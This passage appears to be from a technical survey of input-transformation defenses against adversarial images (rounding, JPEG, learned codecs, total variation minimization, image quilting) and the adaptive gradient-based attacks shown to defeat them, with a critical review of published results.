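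The argument depends on evenly spread pixel values, which some images lack. Images of handwritten digits, for example, are nearly black and white. With 1 bit per pixel, the only threshold is at 0.5, so a perturbation budget of 0.3 can't flip any pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding does protect such images, but photographs have many intermediate values.

In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi measured how rounding affects oblivious attacks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that a small network called MobileNet classified correctly and attacked each in nine ways. Rounding to 4 bits raised average accuracy on the attacked images from 2.8% to 52.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.7 percentage points.

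That average combines very different results. Accuracy was 84% and 82% against two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 5% against FGSM and 4% against an iterated FGSM that is close to PGD. The iterated attack changed pixel values by only about one intensity step. With 4 bits the levels are 17 steps apart, so if the values were evenly spread, only about 6% of the changes remained after rounding, but those were enough to cut accuracy to 4%.

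Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and its iterated version survived because their perturbations were larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one Carlini-Wagner variant made larger perturbations than the iterated attack, in both largest pixel change and Euclidean length, and rounding still restored 79% of its images. A likelier reason is that the Carlini-Wagner search shrinks a perturbation until it barely fools the network, so a small disturbance undoes it. The iterated attack keeps changing the image until it reaches its limit, and its images fooled the network with 99.7% average confidence. This explains FGSM's survival less well, since its images had an average confidence of only 64%, but its perturbations had more than twice the Euclidean length of the iterated attack's.

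Xu and colleagues proposed using rounding as part of a detector, not as a defense on its own. They pointed out that an attacker facing 1-bit rounding could submit an image that looks uniformly gray, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and the rounding would turn it into any black-and-white image the attacker chose. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and several simplified copies, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. On ImageNet it caught 86% of successful adversarial images, but only 43% of those from FGSM, with false alarms on 8% of clean images.

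### An early adaptive attack on rounding

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked rounding on small images with full knowledge of the defense. Because rounding has no useful gradient, they ran the Carlini-Wagner optimizer on the bare classifier. After each step, they rounded the image and checked whether the classifier misclassified the result. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. Like BPDA, the attack used the real transformation to test each attempt, but it computed its gradients at the unrounded image.

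The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried, both for digits rounded to 1 bit and for CIFAR-10 pictures rounded to 3 bits, but it needed larger perturbations. Their average Euclidean length rose from 1.38 to 3.86 for the digits and from 0.214 to 0.945 for the CIFAR-10 pictures. Spread over all the values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the perturbation grew from about 1 intensity step to about 4, and He and colleagues still judged it imperceptible.

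The figures from He and colleagues are upper bounds on the perturbation an attack requires, so the fourfold increase may overstate the protection and need not conflict with the calculation for a linear classifier. Their optimizer had no information about where the rounding thresholds were, and it found images that survived rounding only by chance. An attacker who changed only the pixels near a threshold might have needed a much smaller perturbation.

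Xu and colleagues replied with tests on their digit detector. The adaptive attack fooled it on 68% of images when perturbations could be any size, but many of the resulting images no longer looked like digits. When they clipped every change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. They applied this limit only after the search for perturbations, so an attack that searched within the limit might succeed more often. Digits are also the easiest case for rounding, for the reason given above, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on photographs.

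They also tried randomizing the 1-bit threshold, which cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack on three thresholds at once, a crude form of expectation over transformation, raised it to about 47%, with even larger distortions.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG also rounds values, but it first transforms the image so that the rounding mostly affects detail that viewers barely notice. At a fixed quality setting, the encoder and decoder work as follows.

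1. **Color conversion.** The encoder replaces red, green and blue with one brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two color channels. It averages each 2-by-2 group of values in the color channels into one value, because people see less detail in color than in brightness.
2. **Blocks.** It subtracts 128 from the brightness values and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. **Cosine transform.** It expresses each block B as a sum of 64 wave patterns and computes a coefficient for each, which is the strength of that pattern in the block.
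4. **Rounding.** It divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table Q and rounds the result to a whole number. It then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.
5. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same table entries, adds up the wave patterns and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

The cosine transform of a block is

$$C_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v) \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} B_{xy} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

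where α(0) = 1/√2 and α is 1 otherwise. The coefficient with u = v = 0 is proportional to the average brightness of the block. Larger values of u and v belong to patterns that alternate faster, up to u = v = 7, which is close to a checkerboard of single pixels.

Each decoded coefficient is a multiple of its table entry, so the entry is the rounding step. At quality 75, the steps for brightness are half those in the standard table, ranging from 6 for the lowest-frequency wave across the block to 50 for the highest-frequency pattern.

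Suppose an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by 2 intensity steps out of 255. To move one coefficient as far as possible, the attacker raises the pixels where its pattern is positive and lowers those where it is negative. For the slowest wave (u = 0, v = 1), the coefficient then moves by

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot 8 \cdot \sum_{y=0}^{7}\left|\cos\frac{(2y+1)\pi}{16}\right| \approx 14.5$$

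The same calculation for the fastest pattern gives about 13.1. The attacker can change the two coefficients by almost the same amount, but rounding affects them very differently. The starting coefficients below are invented for illustration.

| | Slowest wave | Fastest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding step at quality 75 | 6 | 50 |
| Coefficient in the clean image | 20 | 4 |
| Clean coefficient after rounding | 18 | 0 |
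| Coefficient in the attacked image | 34.5 | 17.1 |
| Attacked coefficient after rounding | 36 | 0 |
| Change that reaches the classifier | 18 | 0 |

Compression slightly enlarges the slow change and removes the fast one. The fast change would survive only if the clean coefficient were already at least 12, which is rare for such fine detail in a photograph. At this quality, a change of 2/255 can lift 29 of the 64 brightness coefficients from zero to a nonzero value.

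The attacker can't move all 29 that far at once. The cosine transform preserves Euclidean length, so the squared changes in a block add up to at most 256, and moving the slowest wave by 14.5 uses 210 of that. But many coefficients, like many pixel values, already lie near a rounding threshold, so a small change is enough to push them across it. JPEG therefore removes some of the changes an attacker could make and leaves others almost intact, and an oblivious attacker doesn't know which.

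### JPEG against attackers who ignore it

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy tested JPEG compression as a defense on the ImageNet validation set in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). They reasoned that ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so a network learns only from images that compression has already simplified. An adversarial perturbation probably moves an image away from the set of such images, and compressing it again might bring it back.

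FGSM with a budget of 1/255 lowered the accuracy of OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, from 58% to 23%, and JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. At 5/255, accuracy was 11% before compression and 26% after, and at 10/255 it was 9% and 17%. JPEG recovered only part of the loss, even though the attack took a single step and did not account for the compression.

A control experiment showed that the recovery depended on the structure of JPEG's changes as well as their size. For each image attacked at 1/255, the researchers took the change that compression made, shuffled it randomly among the pixels and added it back to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, below the 23% for untreated attacked images. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that compression alone could not guard against adversarial images, a more cautious conclusion than those in several later defense papers.

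### A JPEG that attackers can differentiate

Of all the steps in JPEG, only the rounding lacks a useful derivative. Color conversion, averaging and the cosine transform are all linear. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, therefore replaced the rounding and kept everything else. If [x] is the nearest whole number to x, their substitute is

$$[x] + (x - [x])^3$$

The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope, 3(x − [x])², is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, where a small change in x could change the rounded value. In the worked example, x is 20/6 = 3.33 for the slowest wave, which gives a slope of about 0.33, and 4/50 = 0.08 for the fastest pattern, which gives a slope of about 0.02. An attacker following the gradient therefore favors patterns that are likely to survive compression.

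Shin and Song ran a ten-step attack on a ResNet-50, using this substitute for JPEG in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images with real JPEG. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at an attack budget of 3/255.

| Attack computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
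| Bare classifier (oblivious) | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

An attacker who knows the JPEG quality setting can defeat the compression defense almost completely. But when images made for quality 50 were tested at quality 25, they did no better than images made without accounting for JPEG, and they were much less effective when there was no compression. Shin and Song therefore combined the gradients from all four versions of the system, giving more weight to whichever version the current image fooled least. The combined attack worked at every setting, though slightly less well than an attack made for that setting alone.

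They also ran targeted attacks. At 7/255, oblivious images reached their chosen label 99.2% of the time without JPEG but only 0.1% of the time at quality 25. The combined attack raised the success rate at quality 25 to 69.1%. That result is impressive, but the paper's abstract presents it as a 691-fold improvement, and the ratio is not very informative because 0.1% is one image out of 1,000.

Uesato and colleagues confirmed the weakness without approximating the rounding. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy with JPEG at quality 75 was 15% against PGD images computed on the classifier alone. SPSA, which needs only the outputs of the full system, reduced it to 0%. Shin and Song's success therefore doesn't depend on their particular approximation.

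### Four attacks on the same JPEG defense

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compared several attacks on a newer ResNet-50 behind JPEG. Compression lowered its clean accuracy from about 81% to 70.3%. At a budget of 4/255, the system's accuracy depended heavily on the gradient that the attacker used:

| Attack on JPEG at 4/255 | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious PGD | 10 | 65.7% |
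| Straight-through gradient | 10 | 18.7% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 10 | 8.7% |
| Trained U-Net as stand-in | 100 | 5.2% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 400 | 0.3% |

Räber and colleagues trained the U-Net, an image-to-image network, to imitate JPEG, and used it only in the backward pass. The attack with the U-Net reached 5.2%, compared with 8.7% for differentiable JPEG, but it ran for ten times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that a trained substitute is better. In the 400-step result, measured on 5,000 images, the defense gave almost no protection.

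Räber and colleagues measured 65.7% accuracy under an oblivious attack, compared with 15% for Uesato and colleagues and 9.5% for Shin and Song at quality 75, even though Räber and colleagues allowed a larger attack budget. They used a better-trained network and probably much heavier compression, judging by the ten-point loss in clean accuracy. Accuracy under oblivious attack therefore varies greatly with the setup, but in all three papers a strong attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 1% or less.

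The straight-through gradient did worse than differentiable JPEG with the same number of steps, probably because it gives full weight to the high-frequency patterns that JPEG deletes, whereas Shin and Song's cubic approximation to rounding gives them almost none. If the attacker treats only the rounding as the identity and differentiates the rest of JPEG exactly, the backward pass multiplies by the quantization table entries and divides by them again, and the cosine transform cancels with its inverse. The gradient in the brightness channel is therefore unchanged, as if the attacker had skipped JPEG.

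Compressing the image repeatedly added almost no robustness, although an earlier paper by four of the same researchers had claimed that it strengthened the defense. With a budget of 8/255 and 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy stayed at 67.9% when the researchers attacked through all 50 rounds. It fell to 7.1% when they computed the attack on a system with a single round and tested the images on the system with 50. The single-round system itself scored 5.5%.

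Shin and Song's cubic approximation to rounding could explain the false result. If a scaled coefficient is 0.4 from the nearest whole number, the cubic's slope is 0.48 in the first round of compression. The coefficient is then only 0.064 from the whole number, so the slope falls to about 0.012 in the second round and 0.0000002 in the third. The gradient therefore shrinks almost to zero within a few rounds. But a second real JPEG compression barely changes a just-compressed image, so ignoring it makes the attack only slightly less effective.

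### The same trick for protecting photographs

JPEG can also weaken perturbations that people add for protection. Some tools slightly alter a person's photographs before the person posts them, so that training an image generator on that person's face later gives poor results. Social media sites compress uploads with JPEG, which can remove much of this protection. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes JPEG in the search for the perturbation. It uses a straight-through gradient for the rounding step and quality settings from 95 down to 50.

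Fardin and colleagues report that 91.3% of the protection survives compression at a budget of 8/255. They have tested only four images so far, and they measured the generator's training loss instead of the faces it produces. In 2017, Shin and Song made perturbations resistant to JPEG by passing gradients through it, although Fardin and colleagues believe they are the first to do so. With their choice of gradient, the backward pass carries no information about which brightness patterns JPEG removes. The search gets this information only from the forward pass, when it computes the loss on the compressed image.

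### Learned codecs

A codec is an encoder together with its decoder. In a learned codec both are neural networks: the encoder turns the image into an array of numbers, rounds them, and passes them to the decoder, which reconstructs the image. Training balances three quantities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{rate} + \lambda \cdot \text{distortion} - \beta \cdot \text{realism}$$

The rate is the number of bits in the compressed image. Distortion measures how far each reconstruction is from its original. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs, without comparing any of them with its original. A codec with high realism can replace the exact pattern of leaves on a tree with a different, equally plausible one, while a codec trained only for low distortion tends to blur the leaves.

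Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes a codec hard to attack. The invented texture can obscure the perturbation, and the reconstruction stays close to the kind of image the classifier was trained on. They write in their abstract that the effect is not due to gradient masking and that realistic reconstructions "seem to offer inherent robustness".

Of the codecs tested, Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion, while HiFiC adds realism to a design similar to Hyperprior's. CRDR and MRIC let a user adjust realism through a parameter, β, without changing the network. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the other attacks for ten.

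| Codec | Clean | Oblivious | Codec's own gradient | Straight-through | U-Net stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% | not tested | not tested |
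| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% | not tested | not tested |

Hyperprior shows how misleading a codec's gradient can be. When an attacker differentiated through the codec itself, accuracy was 0.1 points above the clean figure. An oblivious attacker, who didn't know the codec was there, lowered it to 48.8%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers and ran 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% for the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise. When they used the U-Net for the backward pass instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

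The straight-through gradient also worked well on Hyperprior. Hyperprior's clean accuracy of 78.7% suggests that it changed the images very little, which makes the identity a good approximation of it. The other learned codecs changed the images much more, so the straight-through gradient was weak against them. It lowered accuracy by only about five points against high-realism CRDR, which would have looked very robust if no other attack had been tried.

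Räber and colleagues also tried an attack that ignores the classifier and maximizes the difference between an image and its reconstruction. It was nearly harmless at this budget, leaving Hyperprior at 78.8% and high-realism CRDR at 55.7%.

### Does realism make a codec robust?

The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is weak evidence for the claim. Under the best attack on each, accuracy is 1.0% for Hyperprior and 11.8% for HiFiC, which Räber and colleagues count in favor of realism. But HiFiC lowers clean accuracy by 17 points more than Hyperprior does, so it probably discards far more of the image. The attack on HiFiC also used only ten steps, while the attack on Hyperprior used 100.

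Codecs with adjustable realism allow a fairer test of its effect. Increasing realism raised accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 35.9% for CRDR and from 26.7% to 39.0% for MRIC. Part of the gain arises because high realism also improves the classifier's accuracy on clean images. But CRDR's accuracy under attack also rose as a share of its clean accuracy, from about 35% at low realism to about 58% at high realism.

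These figures come from ten-step attacks, and ten steps turned out to be far too few. Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks on 5,000 images:

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Increasing PGD from 10 to 400 steps removes almost half of the apparent robustness at 4/255 and nearly three quarters at 8/255. Realism still helps in the longer attacks, and its relative advantage at 4/255 grows slightly, from 2.2 to 2.5 times the low-realism accuracy. These results support the claim that realism makes CRDR harder to attack with PGD, but they give much less support to the idea that the remaining accuracy is inherent.

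The decline levels off at 4/255, where the last 200 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. This could mean that no adversarial images exist for most of the remaining photographs, or that PGD can make no further progress with an imperfect gradient. Räber and colleagues point out that accuracy falls to 1.3% when the budget rises to 16/255, so the gradient carries some useful information, unlike Hyperprior's. But it could still miss many adversarial images at 4/255.

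Several of the paper's own results suggest that CRDR's gradient is imperfect. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was about 0.32 with high-realism CRDR and 0.33 with low-realism CRDR, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone, so the codec makes the problem worse but realism doesn't seem to. Attacking high-realism CRDR at 8/255 with the gradient from a lower realism setting worked slightly better than using the correct gradient, lowering accuracy to 21.2% rather than 23.9%. When CRDR was applied several times in a row, attacks that used fewer rounds than the defense did better than attacks that matched it, as with JPEG. According to an appendix, CRDR still has some gradient masking that standard PGD does not fully overcome, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

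One of their arguments for masking compares attacks with different numbers of steps. At 16/255, 100 steps with the U-Net stand-in reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 8.0%, while ten steps with the exact gradient left it at 13.9%. They take this as a sign that the exact gradient had become less useful, but 100 steps with the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 2.5%, so the U-Net's advantage came from its extra steps.

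A gradient-free attack such as SPSA, or an attack with smaller steps, would help decide between the two explanations. The listed step size was a quarter of the budget, which is coarse for a 400-step search. Räber and colleagues ran neither test. They also didn't test codecs built on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because that would have taken too much computation. Until someone tries stronger attacks, the 19.2% is an upper bound on CRDR's robust accuracy with this classifier at 4/255.

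Räber and colleagues' experiment with adversarially trained classifiers also counts against inherent robustness. They put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, which had between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. If the codec removed perturbations by returning images to the set of natural photographs, it should have helped these classifiers too. Instead, it lowered the accuracy of all 11, by 4 to 6 points under attack and by 1 to 3 points on clean images. The researchers suggest that the codec may discard features that robust models rely on, or that those models may have overfitted to clean ImageNet photographs and to the noise that PGD produces.

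## Total variation minimization and image quilting

Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction mainly as comparisons for two more elaborate transformations. Total variation minimization rebuilds an image from a random half of its values, and image quilting reassembles it from small pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues expected both to withstand an attacker who knew about them, because both are random and hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to 0% by using the straight-through gradient and averaging over the random draws.

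### Rebuilding an image from half its values

The total variation of an image is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_{\text{neighbors } i,j} |z_i - z_j|$$

Total variation is low for smooth areas, even when a few sharp edges separate them, and high for fine-grained noise. The table shows a patch of nine gray pixels with a dark left column, first clean and then with two perturbations of 0.03 per pixel, just under 8/255.

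| Patch | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Checkerboard perturbation | 0.23, 0.57, 0.63 | 0.17, 0.63, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.63 | 1.68 |
| Every pixel brightened | 0.23, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.63 | 1.20 |

The checkerboard raises total variation by 40%, although no viewer would notice it next to the edge. Guo and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which takes the Euclidean length of the difference between whole neighboring rows and columns. With that formula, the checkerboard raises the total from 0.69 to 0.98, an increase of 41%.

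The defense first discards each color value with probability 0.5. Let X be 1 for a kept value and 0 for a discarded one. The purified image is the z that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i X_i\,(z_i - x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z), \qquad \lambda = 0.03$$

The first term keeps z close to the input at the kept values, and the second penalizes roughness. This formula follows the code that Guo and colleagues released. The formula in their paper has 1 − X instead of X, which would fit z to the discarded values, but the paper's text also describes fitting it to the kept ones.

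Suppose the mask keeps all nine values of the checkerboard patch. Leaving the patch unchanged gives a fit term of 0 and a roughness term of 0.03 × 1.68 = 0.050. Returning it to the clean patch gives a fit term of 0.004 and a roughness term of 0.036, for a total of 0.040. Flattening it to a uniform gray of 0.47 reduces the roughness term to 0 but gives a fit term of 0.156. The clean patch has the lowest total of the three, so the minimization removes the checkerboard and keeps the edge. Discarding half the values roughly halves the fit terms and does not change the order of the totals.

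Two weaknesses follow from the same arithmetic. The defense can't distinguish the checkerboard from fabric or fur whose neighboring pixels differ by 0.06, so it smooths away that texture too. It also doesn't remove a perturbation that brightens every pixel by 0.03, because the total variation stays at 1.20. Guo and colleagues justified the method by saying that perturbations tend to be small and localized. That describes the perturbations existing attacks produced, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can choose broad, gentle changes.

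The objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The released code uses the split Bregman method, which stores the differences between neighboring pixels as separate variables. In each round, it sets every discarded value to roughly the average of its neighbors, and every kept value to a compromise between that average and its original value. It then shrinks the stored differences toward zero and updates a correction term that pulls them back toward the actual differences between pixels. It runs for at most 100 rounds, each with ten sweeps over the image.

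### Replacing every patch with a clean one

Image quilting began in 2001 as a way to synthesize textures. As a defense, it uses a database of 1,000,000 patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken at random from clean ImageNet training photographs. It divides the input into overlapping patches and replaces each with one picked at random from the K closest patches in the database.

Neighboring patches overlap, and a minimum graph cut joins them along the seam where the old and new patches differ least. The pixels on each side of the seam come from the patch on that side. With the released code's default overlap of two pixels, a 224 by 224 image needs 5,329 patches.

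Quilting is appealing because every pixel in its output comes from a clean photograph. Guo and colleagues reasoned that a database of clean patches is unlikely to contain the structures that appear in adversarial images. But the attacker still influences which patches the defense selects. A patch is a list of 75 numbers, and a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.136. Suppose, for illustration, that the closest database patch is 0.50 away, the second closest is 0.52 away, and the two are 0.50 apart. Moving the input patch by just over 0.02, in the direction from the first database patch to the second, would swap their order. Quilting in effect rounds each patch to one of a million irregularly spaced points in 75 dimensions, and an attacker can push patches across its thresholds much as with ordinary rounding.

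Guo and colleagues also tested a simpler random transformation, cropping and rescaling. It cuts out 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each about 16% of the image, enlarges them to 224 by 224 and averages the classifier's predictions. The idea is that a perturbation's effect depends on its exact position and scale, and cropping and rescaling change both.

### Attacks that ignored the transformation

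Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image toward the nearest boundary between categories. All the attacks were untargeted and oblivious. Without a defense, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of images and the others on nearly all.

In the first experiment, this same normally trained ResNet-50 classified the images after each transformation. Cropping and rescaling did best, with 40–60% of attacked images classified correctly, against a ceiling of 76%. Total variation minimization and quilting each reached 30–40%. Quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but it was already low on clean images.

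Cropping had an unfair advantage here because the network had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images, but never on smoothed or quilted ones. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a new ResNet-50 on images from each of the other transformations and tested it on the same adversarial images as before. Accuracy rose substantially for all of them. Quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even at a normalized L2 dissimilarity close to 0.08.

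One ensemble combined the two defenses, giving half the weight to the prediction for a quilted image and splitting the other half among ten total variation reconstructions, each from a new random mask. A larger ensemble also averaged over ten random crops. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, the larger ensemble with an Inception-v4 network classified 70.4–71.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 75.1% of clean ones. Combining defenses added 1–2 percentage points, and using a different architecture from the attacked one added 2–3, though Inception-v4 is also more accurate to begin with.

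These are the most impressive numbers in the paper, but the attacks targeted the original ResNet-50. The attacker had no access to the transformation or to the weights of the network that classified the transformed images.

Total variation minimization has continued to do well against attacks that don't account for it. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) used it to clean attacked aerial photographs and found it effective against all three attacks tested, none of which was designed to get around the cleaning. JPEG compression at quality 50 did little against an iterated FGSM.

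### Attacks on the retrained networks

Guo and colleagues next gave the attacker access to the retrained networks but still withheld the transformations. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses. With the other three transformations, the networks still classified up to about half of the images correctly.

They compared these three with ensemble adversarial training, a method from Florian Tramèr and colleagues. It trains a network on adversarial images computed against several networks, which makes the training attacks more varied. The version they tested was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained only on FGSM images. The table gives accuracy at an average dissimilarity of 0.06.

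| Attack | Cropping-rescaling | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations did far better than the adversarially trained network against every attack except FGSM, which that network was trained on. Combining all three transformations raised accuracy under DeepFool to 51.5%. Guo and colleagues describe their defenses as 18 to 24 times more robust to DeepFool, but that ratio is high largely because its denominator is only 1.8%.

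The comparison is also uneven, as they partly acknowledge. The attacker had complete knowledge of the adversarially trained network, which has no hidden transformation, but only partial knowledge of the other three systems. The adversarially trained network, however, had been trained against one kind of attack, whereas the transformations assumed nothing about the attack. The table therefore shows that training on FGSM gives little protection against iterated attacks, but not that a transformation would outperform adversarial training against an attacker who knows about both.

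The earlier results depended partly on attackers not knowing the retrained network's weights. With quilting and a retrained ResNet-50, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.06 was 64–66% when the attacks targeted the original network and 31–40% when they targeted the retrained one. Attackers who knew the weights could therefore remove nearly half of the remaining accuracy, even though no attack had yet used the transformation.

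In the FGSM row, one step unexpectedly did more damage than ten against total variation minimization. The later steps probably fit the perturbation's fine details to the undefended network, and the smoothing then removes those details. An attack that computed its loss on the defended system would include the effect of the smoothing.

### The argument for randomness

Guo and colleagues favored random and non-differentiable transformations because attackers would struggle to account for them. By that standard, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, is probably a weak defense, since an attacker can backpropagate through it.

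"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" argues that total variation minimization and image quilting are strong defenses because both are random and hard to differentiate. Total variation minimization solves a complicated optimization problem that changes with every random mask. Quilting selects patches from a database, which is a discrete choice, and its graph cuts make a differentiable approximation even harder to build. Because both defenses are random, an attacker has to find one perturbation that works for the whole distribution of possible outputs, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image. The paper therefore suggests that these defenses are stronger than deterministic ones such as JPEG compression, and stronger than adversarial training, which leaves the network differentiable.

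Their experiments provide little evidence for either half of the argument. None of their attacks tried to differentiate through a transformation, so the results would have been the same if every transformation had been differentiable. As evidence for randomness, they pointed to the attacks on the retrained networks, where the three random transformations beat the two deterministic ones. But the random ones also change the image much more than JPEG at quality 75 does, which alone could explain the gap. In the earlier test of retrained networks, quilting did especially well with K = 1, a setting that always uses the closest patch and so involves no randomness.

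Guo and colleagues describe total variation minimization as difficult to differentiate, but for a fixed mask the solver mostly averages and shrinks numbers, so an attacker could in principle backpropagate through every sweep. An attacker could also train a network to imitate the result, but neither approach turned out to be necessary.

### The attack that took the transformations into account

Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for their defenses to future work. Athalye and colleagues carried out such attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random target label. They used Carlini and Wagner's optimization method instead of PGD because the limit was on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For each transformation, they chose how to compute the gradient based on what made it hard to compute.

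| Transformation | Random? | Obstacle to differentiation | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping-rescaling | Yes | None | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No | Rounding | Straight-through |
| JPEG | No | Rounding | Straight-through |
| Total variation minimization | Yes | Iterative solver | Straight-through, averaged over draws |
| Image quilting | Yes | Discrete choice of patches | Straight-through, averaged over draws |

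Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five transformations and reduced accuracy to 0% even with the strongest one. Their attack needed a dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that level, the best defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy under oblivious attacks, and Athalye and colleagues had measured similar accuracy on their own classifier before they adapted the attack.

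Their paper gives two different sizes for this perturbation. The text says that a dissimilarity of 0.01 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, while the table of results lists 0.005. Only the second is possible. Dividing both lengths in the definition of dissimilarity by the square root of the number of pixel values turns them into root-mean-square values:

$$\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x' - x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{RMS}(x' - x) = 0.01 \times \mathrm{RMS}(x)$$

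Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the root-mean-square value RMS(x) can't exceed 1 and the change can't exceed 0.01. A change of 0.05 would require an RMS of 5. The correct figure is 0.005, which corresponds to an RMS of 0.5, a typical value for a photograph. This is about 1.3 intensity steps out of 255, rather than almost 13, so the defenses failed against a much smaller change than the text suggests.

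Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately, with a standard Inception v3 as the classifier, rather than the retrained ResNet-50s or the ensembles that had given Guo and colleagues their best results. Retraining seems unlikely to help much, because it changes the classifier's weights, and the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient exactly whatever the weights are. An ensemble averages several predictions, so its gradient is a weighted sum of gradients that the attacker can already estimate. Both might force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but neither adds a new obstacle to finding one.

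### Why averaging defeats so many possible draws

In total variation minimization, the random mask over 150,528 values has 2 to the power 150,528 possible settings. In image quilting, choosing among ten candidates for each of 5,329 patches gives 10 to the power 5,329 possible images. An attack would be hopeless if it had to defeat each outcome separately.

Averaging gradients over a defense's random draws works because the outcomes are so similar. A useful defense has to give the right answer on clean images for nearly every draw, so all the draws must preserve roughly the same content. Their gradients therefore share a common part, plus a random part that differs from draw to draw. Averaging k independent draws leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the length of the random part by a factor of √k, regardless of how many outcomes are possible.

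Suppose the random part of the gradient is three times as long as the common part. The gradient from one draw then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the common direction. Averaging ten draws raises the similarity to 0.73, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96. The attacker doesn't need 0.96 at every step, because the errors also partly cancel over successive steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns defenders that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder. An image that is adversarial for a moderate number of draws often remains adversarial for new ones.

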